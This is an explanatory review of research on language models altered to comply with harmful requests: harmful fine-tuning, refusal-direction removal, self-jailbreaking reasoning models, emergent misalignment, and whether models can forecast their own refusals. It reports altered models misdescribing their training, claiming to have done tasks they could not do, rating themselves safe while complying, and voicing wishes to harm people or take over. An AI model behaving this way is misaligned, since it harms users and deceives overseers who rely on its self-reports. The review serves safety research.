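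All three methods raised the models' harm scores close to the maximum of 5 on two standard sets of harmful requests, but the altered models could still identify harm.

Kabir and Tiganj showed each model harmful requests and asked how far each request violated safety policies, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much usable harmful guidance it asked for. They took the answers from the probabilities the model gave to each option, so a badly formatted reply couldn't distort the result.

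After reinforcement learning, Llama and Qwen judged the requests about as well as before. They gave the requests high ratings for policy violation and the need to refuse, but then complied with them. After supervised fine-tuning, both models judged the requests much worse. Removing the refusal direction left Llama's judgments almost unchanged but weakened Qwen's.

The collapse may have little to do with harm in particular, because supervised fine-tuning damaged the models generally. Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell from 77% to 2% after supervised fine-tuning but stayed at 77% after reinforcement learning. Qwen kept most of its mathematical ability, but its score for following instructions fell from 69% to 25%. A model that can't follow instructions will probably give poor answers to any question about a request.

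The judging test used only harmful requests, so it couldn't show whether the models still recognized harmless ones. A separate benchmark, ToxiGen, tests whether models can tell hateful statements from harmless ones. After reinforcement learning, Qwen's score was almost unchanged at 83%, and Llama's fell from 85% to 76%. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen scored 59% and Llama scored 43%. Reinforcement learning therefore preserved Qwen's judgment well but may have weakened Llama's.

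Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the internal harm signal, which seems to contradict Kabir and Tiganj's finding. Both findings could be true if the signal survives but the model no longer uses it to answer questions. Kabir and Tiganj may also have trained their models more intensively, since they found large changes throughout the fine-tuned models' internal activity. Measuring both the internal signal and the stated judgment in the same fine-tuned model would help settle the question.

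Kabir and Tiganj also tried to repair the models by restoring the refusal signal to its original strength. This worked well for the models whose refusal direction had been edited out, which is unsurprising because it put back what the edit had removed. It worked partly after reinforcement learning and hardly at all after supervised fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the models to comply with almost any request. When Kabir and Tiganj asked about things that don't exist, the original Llama treated them as real 16% of the time, and the version trained with reinforcement learning did so 97% of the time. For Qwen, the rate rose from 61% to 99%. The trained models also claimed to have completed tasks they had no way to do.

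A short round of further training that rewarded the models for admitting their limits reduced these rates to 2% for Llama and 79% for Qwen. In a separate test of harmful requests, Qwen complied with about 74% both before and after this training, while Llama's compliance fell from 81% to 76%. A model can become more honest about its limits without becoming much more willing to refuse.

The harmful behaviour also spread beyond the categories used in reinforcement learning. Models trained on a single category of harmful request, such as deception, scored about 4.6 out of 5 on average across 16 categories. Models trained on privacy violations were the main exception.

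### What the altered models say about themselves

A model that judges requests correctly can still be wrong about its own behaviour. Kabir and Tiganj asked the altered models how likely they were to refuse harmful requests. The Qwen models generally rated themselves very likely to refuse, although they complied with nearly all such requests. The Llama models altered by reinforcement learning or by removal of the refusal direction did the same. The Llama model altered by supervised fine-tuning gave no rating and instead listed some unrelated harmful principles.

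The models' answers depended on how the question was worded. When Kabir and Tiganj asked whether the models were more likely than a typical assistant to comply with harmful requests, most of the Llama models said yes. The original Llama also said yes, although it usually refused such requests, so a yes is not good evidence of self-knowledge and would not help tell an altered model from a safe one.

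The models also generally gave inaccurate accounts of their own training. Most of the Qwen models denied that any training had changed their behaviour, and all three altered Llama models described harmless training that had never taken place.

These are single published answers to a few questions, so they don't show how often each model would answer this way. They do show that a model can be right that a safe assistant should refuse a request but wrong that it would refuse the request itself, as these models were after reinforcement learning.

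### Does asking a model to reflect bring the refusals back?

If an altered model still recognises harm, reminding it to think about safety might restore its refusals. Kabir and Tiganj added an instruction to consider whether a request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse it. They report that the instruction worked much better after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, and they attribute the difference to reinforcement learning having preserved the model's ability to recognise harm.

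Their own figures support this for only one of the two models. The table shows the average harm score without the reminder, then with it.

| How the researchers altered the model | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful reinforcement learning | 5.0 → 1.0 | 5.0 → 2.7 |
| Harmful supervised fine-tuning | 4.8 → 4.1 | 4.9 → 2.5 |

The reminder's effect differs greatly between the two training methods for Qwen but not for Llama, where it lowered the score by 2.3 points after reinforcement learning and 2.4 points after supervised fine-tuning. Kabir and Tiganj nevertheless describe the fine-tuned models as showing negligible sensitivity to the reminder.

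The Llama result is a problem for their explanation because the fine-tuned model's harm score fell by half even though its stated judgments had collapsed. The model may still have had some sense of harm that the questions didn't pick up. Or the longer prompt may have confused a badly damaged model into producing nonsense instead of harmful advice, which would also lower the score because a harm score can't distinguish nonsense from a refusal.

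Some evidence suggests that the fine-tuned Llama was prone to producing nonsense. In the separate test, it complied with 46% of harmful requests, and only 67% of those responses were valid. After reinforcement learning, Llama complied with 81%, and 82% of those responses were valid. Counting the actual refusals among the low-scoring responses would show which explanation is right.

The comparison uses two small models and a single training run for each combination of model and training method. Another run could give different results, especially for a difference as small as the one between the two Llama scores. The training settings also differed between methods, which Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge may account for some of the damage they attribute to supervised fine-tuning.

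### Reasoning models that talk themselves into complying

Models can also stop refusing harmful requests after training that has nothing to do with harm. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers often train them to do this on problems in mathematics, science or programming. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested nine such models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 313 plainly harmful requests without using jailbreaks.

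Before the reasoning training, the models gave harmful responses to less than 5% of the requests. Afterwards, the rate was between 60% and 95%. Even a mostly unhelpful answer counted as harmful if it included one useful detail, but the same standard applied to the original models.

The chains of thought often contained an excuse that the user had not offered. When asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model supposed that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. Others decided that a question was hypothetical, or that the information was for education or fiction. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, and they found it in 20% to 60% of the harmful responses, depending on the model. They used GPT-5 to find the excuses, and its labels closely matched their own for 250 chains of thought.

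The models could still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked the models to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, the models labeled 95–99% of them unsafe. The test included no harmless requests, so it can't rule out that the models call nearly everything unsafe.

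Yong and Bach examined the internals of one of the models, s1.1-7B, which other researchers had made by training Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 reasoning examples. Even before it began to reason, s1.1-7B had a much stronger tendency to comply than Qwen2.5 7B. The excuses in its reasoning then appeared to weaken its recognition of harm.

To test whether the excuses caused this, the researchers paused the model after an excuse and had it rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone, leaving everything before it unchanged. In 102 cases, the original excuses lowered the harm signal by an average of 2.9 units and raised the compliance signal by 3.1, while the rewritten sentences changed both by 0.2 units or less. Strengthening the harm signal right after an excuse also made the model refuse more often.

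The models that Kabir and Tiganj altered with reinforcement learning judged a request harmful and complied anyway. In s1.1-7B, by contrast, the recognition of harm itself seems to fade as the model reasons, so it may call a request harmful at the start and treat it as much less harmful by the time it answers. Asking the model for a verdict at both points would show whether its stated judgment changes along with this recognition.

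Yong and Bach reduced the problem fairly easily by adding 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to s1.1-7B's original training data and retraining it. Its rate of harmful responses fell from 80% to 5%, while its science and mathematics scores stayed about the same. In a similar Llama model, the rate of harmful responses fell from 82% to 8%. But a varied set of real jailbreaks still worked 20% of the time on the retrained s1.1-7B and 25% on the retrained Llama model.

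About 37% of the retrained s1.1-7B's safe responses still had an excuse in the chain of thought, but the model refused anyway, so an excuse isn't enough to make a model comply. Excuses seem to matter most when earlier training has made the model too willing to help.

Excuses also can't explain all of the harmful responses, since between 40% and 80% of them had no excuse in the chain of thought. Yong and Bach limited the models to 500 tokens of reasoning, so some may have reached that limit before writing an excuse or before reconsidering one. In the other cases, the increased tendency to comply may have been enough by itself.

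## Can models predict what they will refuse and how they will be graded?

Models can usually predict whether they will refuse a plainly worded request, especially if it is clearly harmless or harmful. But that doesn't show much self-knowledge, because anyone who can judge how harmful a request looks could make nearly the same predictions. There is much less evidence on whether an ordinary model can predict how a judge will score the harm in its response.

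### The refusal experiment

Gondil asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then compared the predictions with what the models did in a fresh context. The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics, including weapons, hacking, fraud and hate speech, at five levels: clearly safe, edgy but benign, borderline, likely harmful and clearly harmful. Gondil also used two paraphrases of each request, for a total of about 900 predictions per model, with some extra wordings for Llama.

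Along with each forecast, the model rated how harmful the request was. An automated classifier sorted the actual responses into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Gondil counted partial refusals as refusals.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 0.017 | 3.25 | +0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 0.048 | 3.51 | −0.42 |
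| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 0.095 | 2.40 | +0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 0.216 | 3.29 | −0.86 |

Sonnet 4.5 was right on 98% of its highest-confidence forecasts and, by subtraction, about 80% of the others, so its less confident forecasts could help pick out cases for people to check. Llama was less accurate when it was most confident. It was right on 76% of its highest-confidence forecasts and about 94% of the rest.

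### Separating sensitivity from bias

The last two columns, sensitivity and criterion, come from signal detection theory, which assumes that a model predicts refusal when the evidence for it passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes sensitivity as the distance between the average evidence in cases the model refuses and in cases it doesn't, measured in units of the evidence's spread. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those two averages.

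d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The hit rate H is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted. The false alarm rate F is the share of compliant responses for which it predicted a refusal. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the predictions do not distinguish refusals from compliant responses, and a negative c means the model is biased towards predicting refusal.

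Sonnet 4 made 60 false alarms and missed 3 refusals. Its published d′ and c fit a total of about 235 refusals and 665 compliant responses. Gondil adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, which prevents a perfect score from producing an infinite value:

H = 232.5 / 236 = 0.985, and F = 60.5 / 666 = 0.091

d′ = 2.17 − (−1.34) = 3.51

c = −½ × (2.17 − 1.34) = −0.42

Sonnet 4 predicted about 292 refusals, of which 232 (79%) happened. When it predicted that it would comply, it almost always did. Its predictions were 93% accurate overall, compared with 74% for assuming that it would always comply. Cohen's kappa between its predictions and its behavior is about 0.83.

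Llama's results show that accuracy depends on the threshold for predicting refusal as well as on sensitivity (d′). Its d′ was close to Sonnet 4.5's, so it could distinguish the requests it would refuse from those it would answer. But its threshold was far too low, and it predicted refusal for many requests that it went on to answer. GPT-5.2 distinguished the two kinds of request less well but made fewer errors overall because its threshold was more balanced.

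Llama's exact figures are doubtful, though. Its d′, c and accuracy together imply that it refused about 8% of requests, but its accuracy on different groups of requests implies that it consistently refused nearly 40%. If the second figure is right, its d′ is probably lower than 3.29. Both sets of figures show the excess of false alarms.

### Where the forecasts go wrong

All four models forecast much less well when their behaviour changed with the wording of the request.

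| How often the model refused the request | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never, or almost never | 98.8% | 93.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| About a third of the time | 77.8% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| About two thirds of the time | 78.8% | 75.0% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Always, or almost always | 96.5% | 100% | 95.8% | 98.9% |

Gondil also reports lower sensitivity on inconsistent requests (d′ between 0.5 and 2.1) than on consistent ones (between 1.5 and 2.8). GPT-5.2 scored 0.51 on inconsistent requests and 1.78 on consistent ones. This comparison is weaker than it looks because if a model answered all three wordings of a request, there were no refusals for it to predict and so no hit rate. The correction for extreme values then sets the hit rate to 0.5, and with GPT-5.2's accuracy of 96.4% this gives a d′ of about 1.8, almost exactly the published figure. The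 drop from GPT-5.2's overall d′ of 2.40 to 0.51 on inconsistent requests doesn't have this problem, and neither do the accuracies in the table.

Some of these errors were close to unavoidable. If a model refuses one of three wordings of a request, a forecaster that gives the same answer for all three can be right at most 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 was inconsistent across wordings on 75 of the 300 requests and predicted about 67% of its responses to them correctly. Those requests account for nearly three quarters of its errors. The two Claude models were inconsistent on only 32 to 38 requests and did somewhat better than 67% on them, so their predictions partly tracked which wording would set off a refusal.

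Gondil tested each request in three wordings, so a model's refusal rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. This largely explains why Gondil found almost no requests that a model refused 40% to 60% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that models' behaviour is rarely ambiguous, as Gondil suggests.

Repeated runs of the same prompt show more variation. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) gave four small models 876 harmful requests and ran each request 20 times with different random settings. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one type of response (refusal, partial answer or full compliance). For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the verdict from many runs 92.5% of the time. Even a model that knew its own tendencies perfectly would therefore mispredict some individual responses. If larger models vary as much, Sonnet 4.5's 95.7% may be close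 to the maximum possible.

Errors were most frequent on requests that Gondil labelled "likely harmful". Sonnet 4 was wrong on 20.7% of these and 9.0% of those labelled "borderline". The models refused 57% of likely harmful requests but only 0.3% of borderline ones, so the boundary between answering and refusing evidently fell among the likely harmful requests, where their behaviour was uncertain.

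Most of the errors at that level were false alarms. Gondil's explanation is that the models recognise these requests as harmful but refuse only at a higher level of harm than they predict. The same explanation fits the borderline requests, where Sonnet 4 would have been more accurate if it had always predicted compliance. There were twice as many borderline requests, so the two levels contributed similar numbers of errors, about 31 and 27.

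### Differences between topics

Gondil describes weapons as the hardest topic for every model, with accuracies of 86% to 92%, but GPT-5.2 did worse on hate speech (82%) and fraud (84%). The Claude models were right on 99% to 100% of hate speech requests.

Gondil suggests that models forecast best on topics where training gave them a clear policy. Policy is likely to be clearer for hate speech, which has few legitimate uses, than for explosives, where a question may come from a history or chemistry student. This explanation is plausible for Claude, but the experiment did not measure how clear each model's training was. Each model also made only about 90 forecasts per topic, so a gap of two or three percentage points between topics amounts to two or three forecasts.

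### Does the model know itself, or just the request?

A model could predict its refusals without knowing anything about itself, by judging how harmful a request is and assuming that AI assistants refuse harmful requests. Gondil's figures suggest that this would work nearly as well as Sonnet 4's own predictions. The published refusal rates for the two middle levels fit Sonnet 4's totals if it refused nearly all the clearly harmful requests and none of the safe ones. In that case, a rule that predicts refusal for the top two levels and compliance for the other three would be right about 93% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Sonnet 4.

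Gondil had no control for this, such as asking one model to forecast another's refusals. Blandfort and Pawar used such controls with 12 models and nine tests of behaviours such as lying under pressure and giving in to a user's objections. When models saw the exact test questions, their forecasts of their own rates correlated with the measured rates at 0.24. Forecasts about "capable AI agents in general" did about as well, at 0.28, and other models' forecasts about themselves predicted a model's measured rates better, at 0.35.

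Naming the model changed the answers in one respect. On tests where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models gave lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 when models had only a description of the situation, and 0.09 when they could see the exact questions.

These correlations aren't directly comparable with Gondil's accuracies, which look far better, because the tasks differ. Gondil's requests range from school-level questions to demands for serious crimes, so the extremes are easy to sort. Blandfort and Pawar asked which situations within a single test would produce more bad behaviour, and those situations differ more subtly. They didn't test refusals of the kind Gondil studied, so their result makes it likely, but not certain, that Gondil's models also relied on general knowledge.

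The best-known evidence for real self-knowledge comes from an earlier paper, *Looking Inward*. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model to answer questions about how it would respond to a prompt, such as what the second character of its response would be or whether it would choose an even number. They then fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first model's responses. If the first model's answers came only from the training examples, a second model of equal ability should have done as well.

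Each model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the other model did. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. After further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its forecasts matched the new behaviour (35.4%) better than the old (21.7%), although none of that training involved forecasting.

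The advantage was narrow. Before the fine-tuning, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even afterwards, they couldn't predict features of long responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. The advantage also disappeared for a behaviour closer to safety, changing an answer when the user asks "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

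Later researchers disagree about how to interpret the advantage. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and each model is most similar to itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested 21 open models without special training and found no introspection about grammar. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour more than explanations by other models did, even stronger ones. Some of that benefit may come from the model having seen its own reasoning, but the benefit also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning first.

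None of these studies tested whether a model predicts its own refusals better than another model could. Gondil's experiment could easily be extended to test this.

### From single requests to general rules

Forecasts get much worse when the model has to describe its policy without seeing a request. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) asked four models for their rules in 45 categories of harm, then sent them harmful requests in each category. The score below is the average share of responses that followed the stated rule.

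| Model | Categories it said it would always refuse | Followed its stated rules | Refused original requests | Refused reworded requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 44% | 0.80 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 0.55 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76% | 0.29 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 0.25 | 56% | 19% |

DeepSeek and Llama refused far less than their stated rules required. OpenAI's o4-mini followed its stated rules most closely, but it gave no usable rule for 13 of the 45 categories, sometimes because it refused to discuss its policy. Some of its refusals came from a content filter run by the hosting service, but Mittal counted them as the model's own.

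The low scores depend heavily on rewording. The test used 450 original requests and 9,000 reworded ones, with changes such as misspellings, dialect or translation into Chinese. Mittal's first-pass classifier looked for 48 refusal phrases and counted most substantial responses without one as compliance. If the phrases were only in English, the classifier would have missed refusals in Chinese and overstated the drop in refusals.

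Breaking a stated rule isn't always harmful either. DeepSeek said it would always refuse requests in the category "religious proselytizing", then wrote a friendly Facebook post promoting Hinduism. The rule described its behaviour inaccurately, but few people would call the post dangerous.

### What a correct refusal forecast leaves out

No outside judge rated the harm in the responses, so Gondil's accuracies measure only how well models predict their own behaviour. Gondil also used direct requests, without jailbreaks. Ding and colleagues found that models often comply with disguised requests even though they call those requests harmful when asked. A model that bases its forecast on how harmful a request looks would therefore probably predict that it will refuse some requests it then complies with. The altered models that Kabir and Tiganj tested made this kind of error even on direct requests.

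Accuracy depends more on how refusal is defined than on which model is tested. The prompt was "Will you refuse to answer this request?", which doesn't specify whether a partial refusal counts. When Gondil counted only full refusals, accuracy changed by 15 to 32 points for the Claude and GPT models. GPT-5.2 fell to 56.8%, well below Llama, which stayed at 79.7% because it rarely gives partial refusals. The ranking in the first table holds only when partial refusals are counted as refusals.

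An automated classifier assigned all the labels. Gondil checked 100 of them and reports perfect agreement on clearly safe requests, but nobody formally checked the difficult cases, where a polite redirection could count as either a partial refusal or partial compliance.

### Predicting a judge's score

Predicting a grade is closer to assessing harm than predicting a refusal is, because the grade comes from an outside judge. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) had two small base models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B, answer open-ended questions and predict the scores that GPT-5.4 would give. Base models have learned to produce text but have not been trained as assistants.

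The judge scored helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each from 0 to 9, but did not score harm. A model that predicts these scores well might still be unable to predict a harm score, because clear and accurate instructions for a crime could earn high marks on all five.

The measure of success was:

agreement = (1 − average error / 9)²

Before any special training, Qwen scored between 0.50 and 0.70 on four sets of questions. The researchers conclude that the ability is largely present from the start, but the lower scores are weak evidence for this. Qwen scored 0.50 and 0.52 on the two hardest sets. A model that always answered 5 would score about 0.52 even if the judge's scores were spread evenly from 0 to 9, because it would be off by 2.5 points on average.

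Training on 160 examples raised Qwen's agreement with the judge from 0.63 to 0.73 on one set of questions, which corresponds to a drop in average error from roughly 1.8 points to 1.3. The training alternated between rewarding good answers with accurate self-scores and teaching the model the judge's actual scores. Most answers got middling scores, so the researchers included more of the very high and very low ones so that the model would also learn to predict the extremes. The improvement held when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded the answers, so Qwen hadn't merely learned GPT-5.4's scoring habits. However, all three judges are language models, and no human rated the responses.

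No published study seems to have asked a range of ordinary assistants to predict a judge's harm scores for their own responses. The closest test with harm scores, by Weckauff and colleagues, mainly studied models fine-tuned to misbehave. A study of ordinary assistants would need many harmful responses, which well-trained assistants seldom give to plain requests, so it would probably have to use jailbreaks.

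## Do models fine-tuned into harmful behaviour describe themselves as harmful?

Some do, but others describe themselves as safe while giving harmful responses on many subjects. How a model describes itself seems to depend more on the kind of fine-tuning data than on how harmful the model becomes.

Most of the evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, which Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers, and the model began to say it wanted to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got a similar effect by training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

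The training data contained no examples of this wider harm and no statement that the model was harmful, so if the model describes itself as harmful, the description must come from a change that fine-tuning made inside it.

### Describing a learned habit

Models can sometimes describe a habit they learned only from examples. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reported this ability, known as behavioural self-awareness. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of that paper's tests. They trained models to prefer risky gambles to guaranteed rewards, to write insecure code, or to steer people into saying a chosen word, then asked them questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?"

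The gambling model described its behaviour correctly every time. The insecure-code model, a version of Qwen 2.5 32B for programmers, did so in 82% to 85% of its answers, depending on the fine-tuning method. The word-game model did so in 56% to 72% of its answers.

Each self-description seems tied to its particular habit. Bozoukov and colleagues produced these descriptions by adding a single direction to a model's internal activity, but the directions for gambling and insecure code were almost unrelated. With the gambling direction added, only about 20% of answers to questions about code described the code as insecure. If models had one general ability to observe their own behaviour, there would probably be more overlap.

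Models can also describe a habit they were trained on more easily than a side effect of that training. The training data contains thousands of examples of insecure code, but none of the model insulting people or recommending crime.

### Wrong trivia and insecure code

Vaugrante and colleagues tested whether models also report the side effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 insecure answers to coding tasks. They then retrained each of the six fine-tuned models on correct answers of the same kind. This gave 15 models, including the three originals.

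To measure harm, the researchers gave each model 320 provocative prompts, such as a request to comment on women in science and engineering, and collected ten responses to each. GPT-4.1 itself judged the responses, and only the most harmful of the ten for each prompt counted.

The researchers asked models to assess themselves in four formats: choosing a word, giving a number, marking a rating scale, and replying in one of two languages. In the language format, for example, a model had to follow a rule that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful agents in German.

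The researchers collected 500 answers in each of four formats and averaged the results into one score from 0 to 1. In a separate test of intentions, the models were given imaginary situations and chose between two actions, such as avoiding harm or accepting it when it served their goals.

| Models (average of three sizes) | Judged harm | Self-rated harm | Harmful intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
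| Trained on wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Then retrained on correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Trained on insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Then retrained on secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

The models rated themselves as more harmful after they became harmful and less harmful after retraining, so the rank correlation between their self-ratings and judged harm was as high as 0.79.

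Much of that correlation comes from the extremes. The three original models scored close to zero on both measures, and the three trained on wrong trivia scored at or near the top. For the other nine, the published averages give a correlation of only about 0.2. For example, GPT-4.1 nano's retrained trivia version rated itself less harmful than its retrained code version did (0.17 against 0.31), although its judged harm was much higher (0.60 against 0.23). Removing the extremes lowers almost any correlation, and nine models are too few for a precise figure. Still, the self-ratings separated safe models from very harmful ones much better than they ranked the models in between.

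Retraining changed the trivia models' self-ratings more than their behaviour. Judged harm moved 44% of the way back to its original level, while self-rated harm moved 80%. Most of the remaining harm was in the two smaller models. In the code models, by contrast, judged harm moved 47% of the way back and self-rated harm 38%.

Counting only the worst of ten responses may explain part of the trivia result. Suppose retraining cut the chance of a harmful response from 50% to 5%. The chance of at least one harmful response in ten would fall only from nearly 100% to 40%, so the measure would miss much of the improvement. The trivia models' self-ratings may therefore have followed their typical behaviour more closely than the table suggests.

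The code models' self-ratings have a different weakness. These models often answered questions with code or irrelevant text, and the researchers scored ambiguous answers as 0.5 in the word and language formats. A model that produced only nonsense would therefore score 0.5 in both formats and appear to rate itself as moderately harmful. Some of the code models' average of 0.36 could come from such answers.

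### Six kinds of training data

Weckauff and colleagues varied the training data more widely and found models that called themselves aligned despite being very harmful. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data, then repeated some of the tests on Llama 3.1 70B.

In the main test, models chose between a description of an aligned AI system and a description of a misaligned one. The researchers used 150 pairs of descriptions and varied which came first. A typical aligned system challenged stereotypes and declined dangerous requests, while a typical misaligned one considered gender equality unnecessary.

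The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned description. For Qwen, it also shows the share of 350 prompts on which the worst of ten responses was harmful. The ranges cover the three models trained on financial, sports and medical advice.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen's harmful responses | Qwen chose "misaligned" | Llama chose "misaligned" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 95% |
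| Extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 76% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% | 1% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% | 10% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% | 14% |

Weckauff and colleagues say the first three models have a "coherent persona" and the last three an "inverted persona". Kabir and Tiganj saw a similar mismatch in models they had altered to comply with harmful requests. Most of these models rated themselves likely to refuse.

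The insecure-code model's answer may be less wrong than it looks. If its ten responses to a prompt were independent, a worst-of-ten rate of 65% could mean that as few as 10% of single responses were harmful. A model that behaves well nine times out of ten resembles the aligned system more closely, though it still shouldn't be trusted.

This defence doesn't work for the models trained on security and legal advice. By the same calculation, at least 30% of the security model's single responses were harmful, and at least 22% of the legal model's. For the models that called themselves misaligned, the minimum is between 18% and 23%. The security and legal models gave the opposite answer, though the worst-of-ten rates don't suggest they were less harmful.

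### Recognising and scoring their own responses

Weckauff and colleagues also showed each model one of its own responses next to an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to produce. The Qwen model trained on financial advice chose its own response 99% of the time when that response was clearly harmful. The sports and medical models did so 93% and 88% of the time. When their own response was harmless, all three chose it about half the time or less.

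The insecure-code model did the reverse. It chose its own harmless responses 97% of the time but its own harmful ones only 14%. The security and legal models showed the same pattern, as did the Llama versions, though less strongly.

The design makes it hard to call this recognition. The original Qwen wrote every alternative and was instructed to make it harmful if the model's own response was harmless, and vice versa. A model could therefore score 99% on its harmful responses by always choosing the more harmful of the two, without recognising any of its own writing. The test mostly repeats the question about the two AI systems with specific examples. Pairing a model's harmful response with an equally harmful one from another model would test recognition better.

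Score prediction gave a different result. All six models made the financial model's error of guessing too high for harmless responses and too low for harmful ones, both before answering a question and after seeing their own response. Seeing the response improved the predictions only modestly, so the models' main difficulty was rating harm rather than predicting what they would write.

These errors may not come from a malicious character that makes harmful advice seem normal and caution seem odd. The models that called themselves aligned made the same errors, and so did all six models when they rated other models' responses. When the judge had scored a response 1, the model trained on financial advice typically rated it about two points higher.

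Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation. If a model can only partly tell harmful responses from harmless ones, its best estimate of the score for either kind will lie between their two averages, even if it has no bias towards excusing harmful responses. Weckauff and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out with their data.

### Separate directions for harm and self-description

To see why models' behaviour and self-descriptions might not match, Weckauff and colleagues compared the models' internal activity during the two tasks. They computed one direction in this activity that separated harmful responses from harmless ones, and another that separated answers of "misaligned" from answers of "aligned". The two directions were almost unrelated in every model. A classifier trained on one task was also unreliable on the other.

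This fits the idea that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour without changing its self-description to match. But it doesn't explain why only some models gave mismatched answers, because the directions were just as unrelated in the models that correctly called themselves misaligned.

The two directions also come from very different tasks, one using free responses about sensitive subjects and the other largely single words and numbers. Two unconnected directions in a large model usually have little similarity, so this result would be likely even if some third process linked the model's behaviour to its self-description. Steering a model along one direction and measuring the effect on the other task would be a stronger test.

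### Do the two studies conflict?

Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that models can give useful signals about their own safety when asked, while Weckauff and colleagues warn that a monitor relying on self-reports would classify some harmful models as safe. The two groups' measurements agree more closely than their conclusions.

Weckauff and colleagues also used the four graded formats from the earlier study. The three Qwen models that always chose the aligned description scored between 0.28 and 0.41 on the scale from aligned to misaligned, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code averaged 0.40 on that scale, compared with 0.05 for their original versions, and 0.36 on the scale from harmless to harmful, compared with 0.02. In both studies, the models moved roughly a third of the way towards the harmful end. Vaugrante and colleagues emphasise this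 movement, while Weckauff and colleagues emphasise that the models still picked the aligned description.

A forced choice can turn a moderate score into an all-or-nothing result. A model that rates itself at 0.35 is closer to the aligned end, so it could reasonably choose the aligned description every time. The intentions test in the first table also forced a choice between two options, and its results suggest the same effect. The trivia models rated themselves at 0.62 but chose harmful intentions 92% of the time, while the code models rated themselves at 0.36 and chose them 19% of the time. The intentions test also asked different questions from the self-rating, so the format may not be the only reason its results were more extreme.

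Majority voting may have made the Qwen results look more one-sided than they were. Weckauff and colleagues asked about each pair of descriptions ten times and counted the majority answer. If a model called itself misaligned in one run out of ten, the majority answer would almost never show it. But if it did so in three runs out of ten, the misaligned description should have won for about 7 of the 150 pairs, and it won for none.

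These differences in method explain most of the conflicting results on insecure code. They don't explain why Qwen described itself in opposite ways after fine-tuning on bad legal advice and after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, even though both made it similarly harmful.

### Why the training data might matter

Fine-tuning on insecure code seems to change how a model describes itself only slightly. Vaugrante and colleagues gave their models a moral questionnaire designed for people. They scored answers to the items about caring for others on a scale from −0.5, the original models' side, to 0.5, the opposite side. The original models scored −0.43, the insecure-code models −0.37 and the trivia models 0.15.

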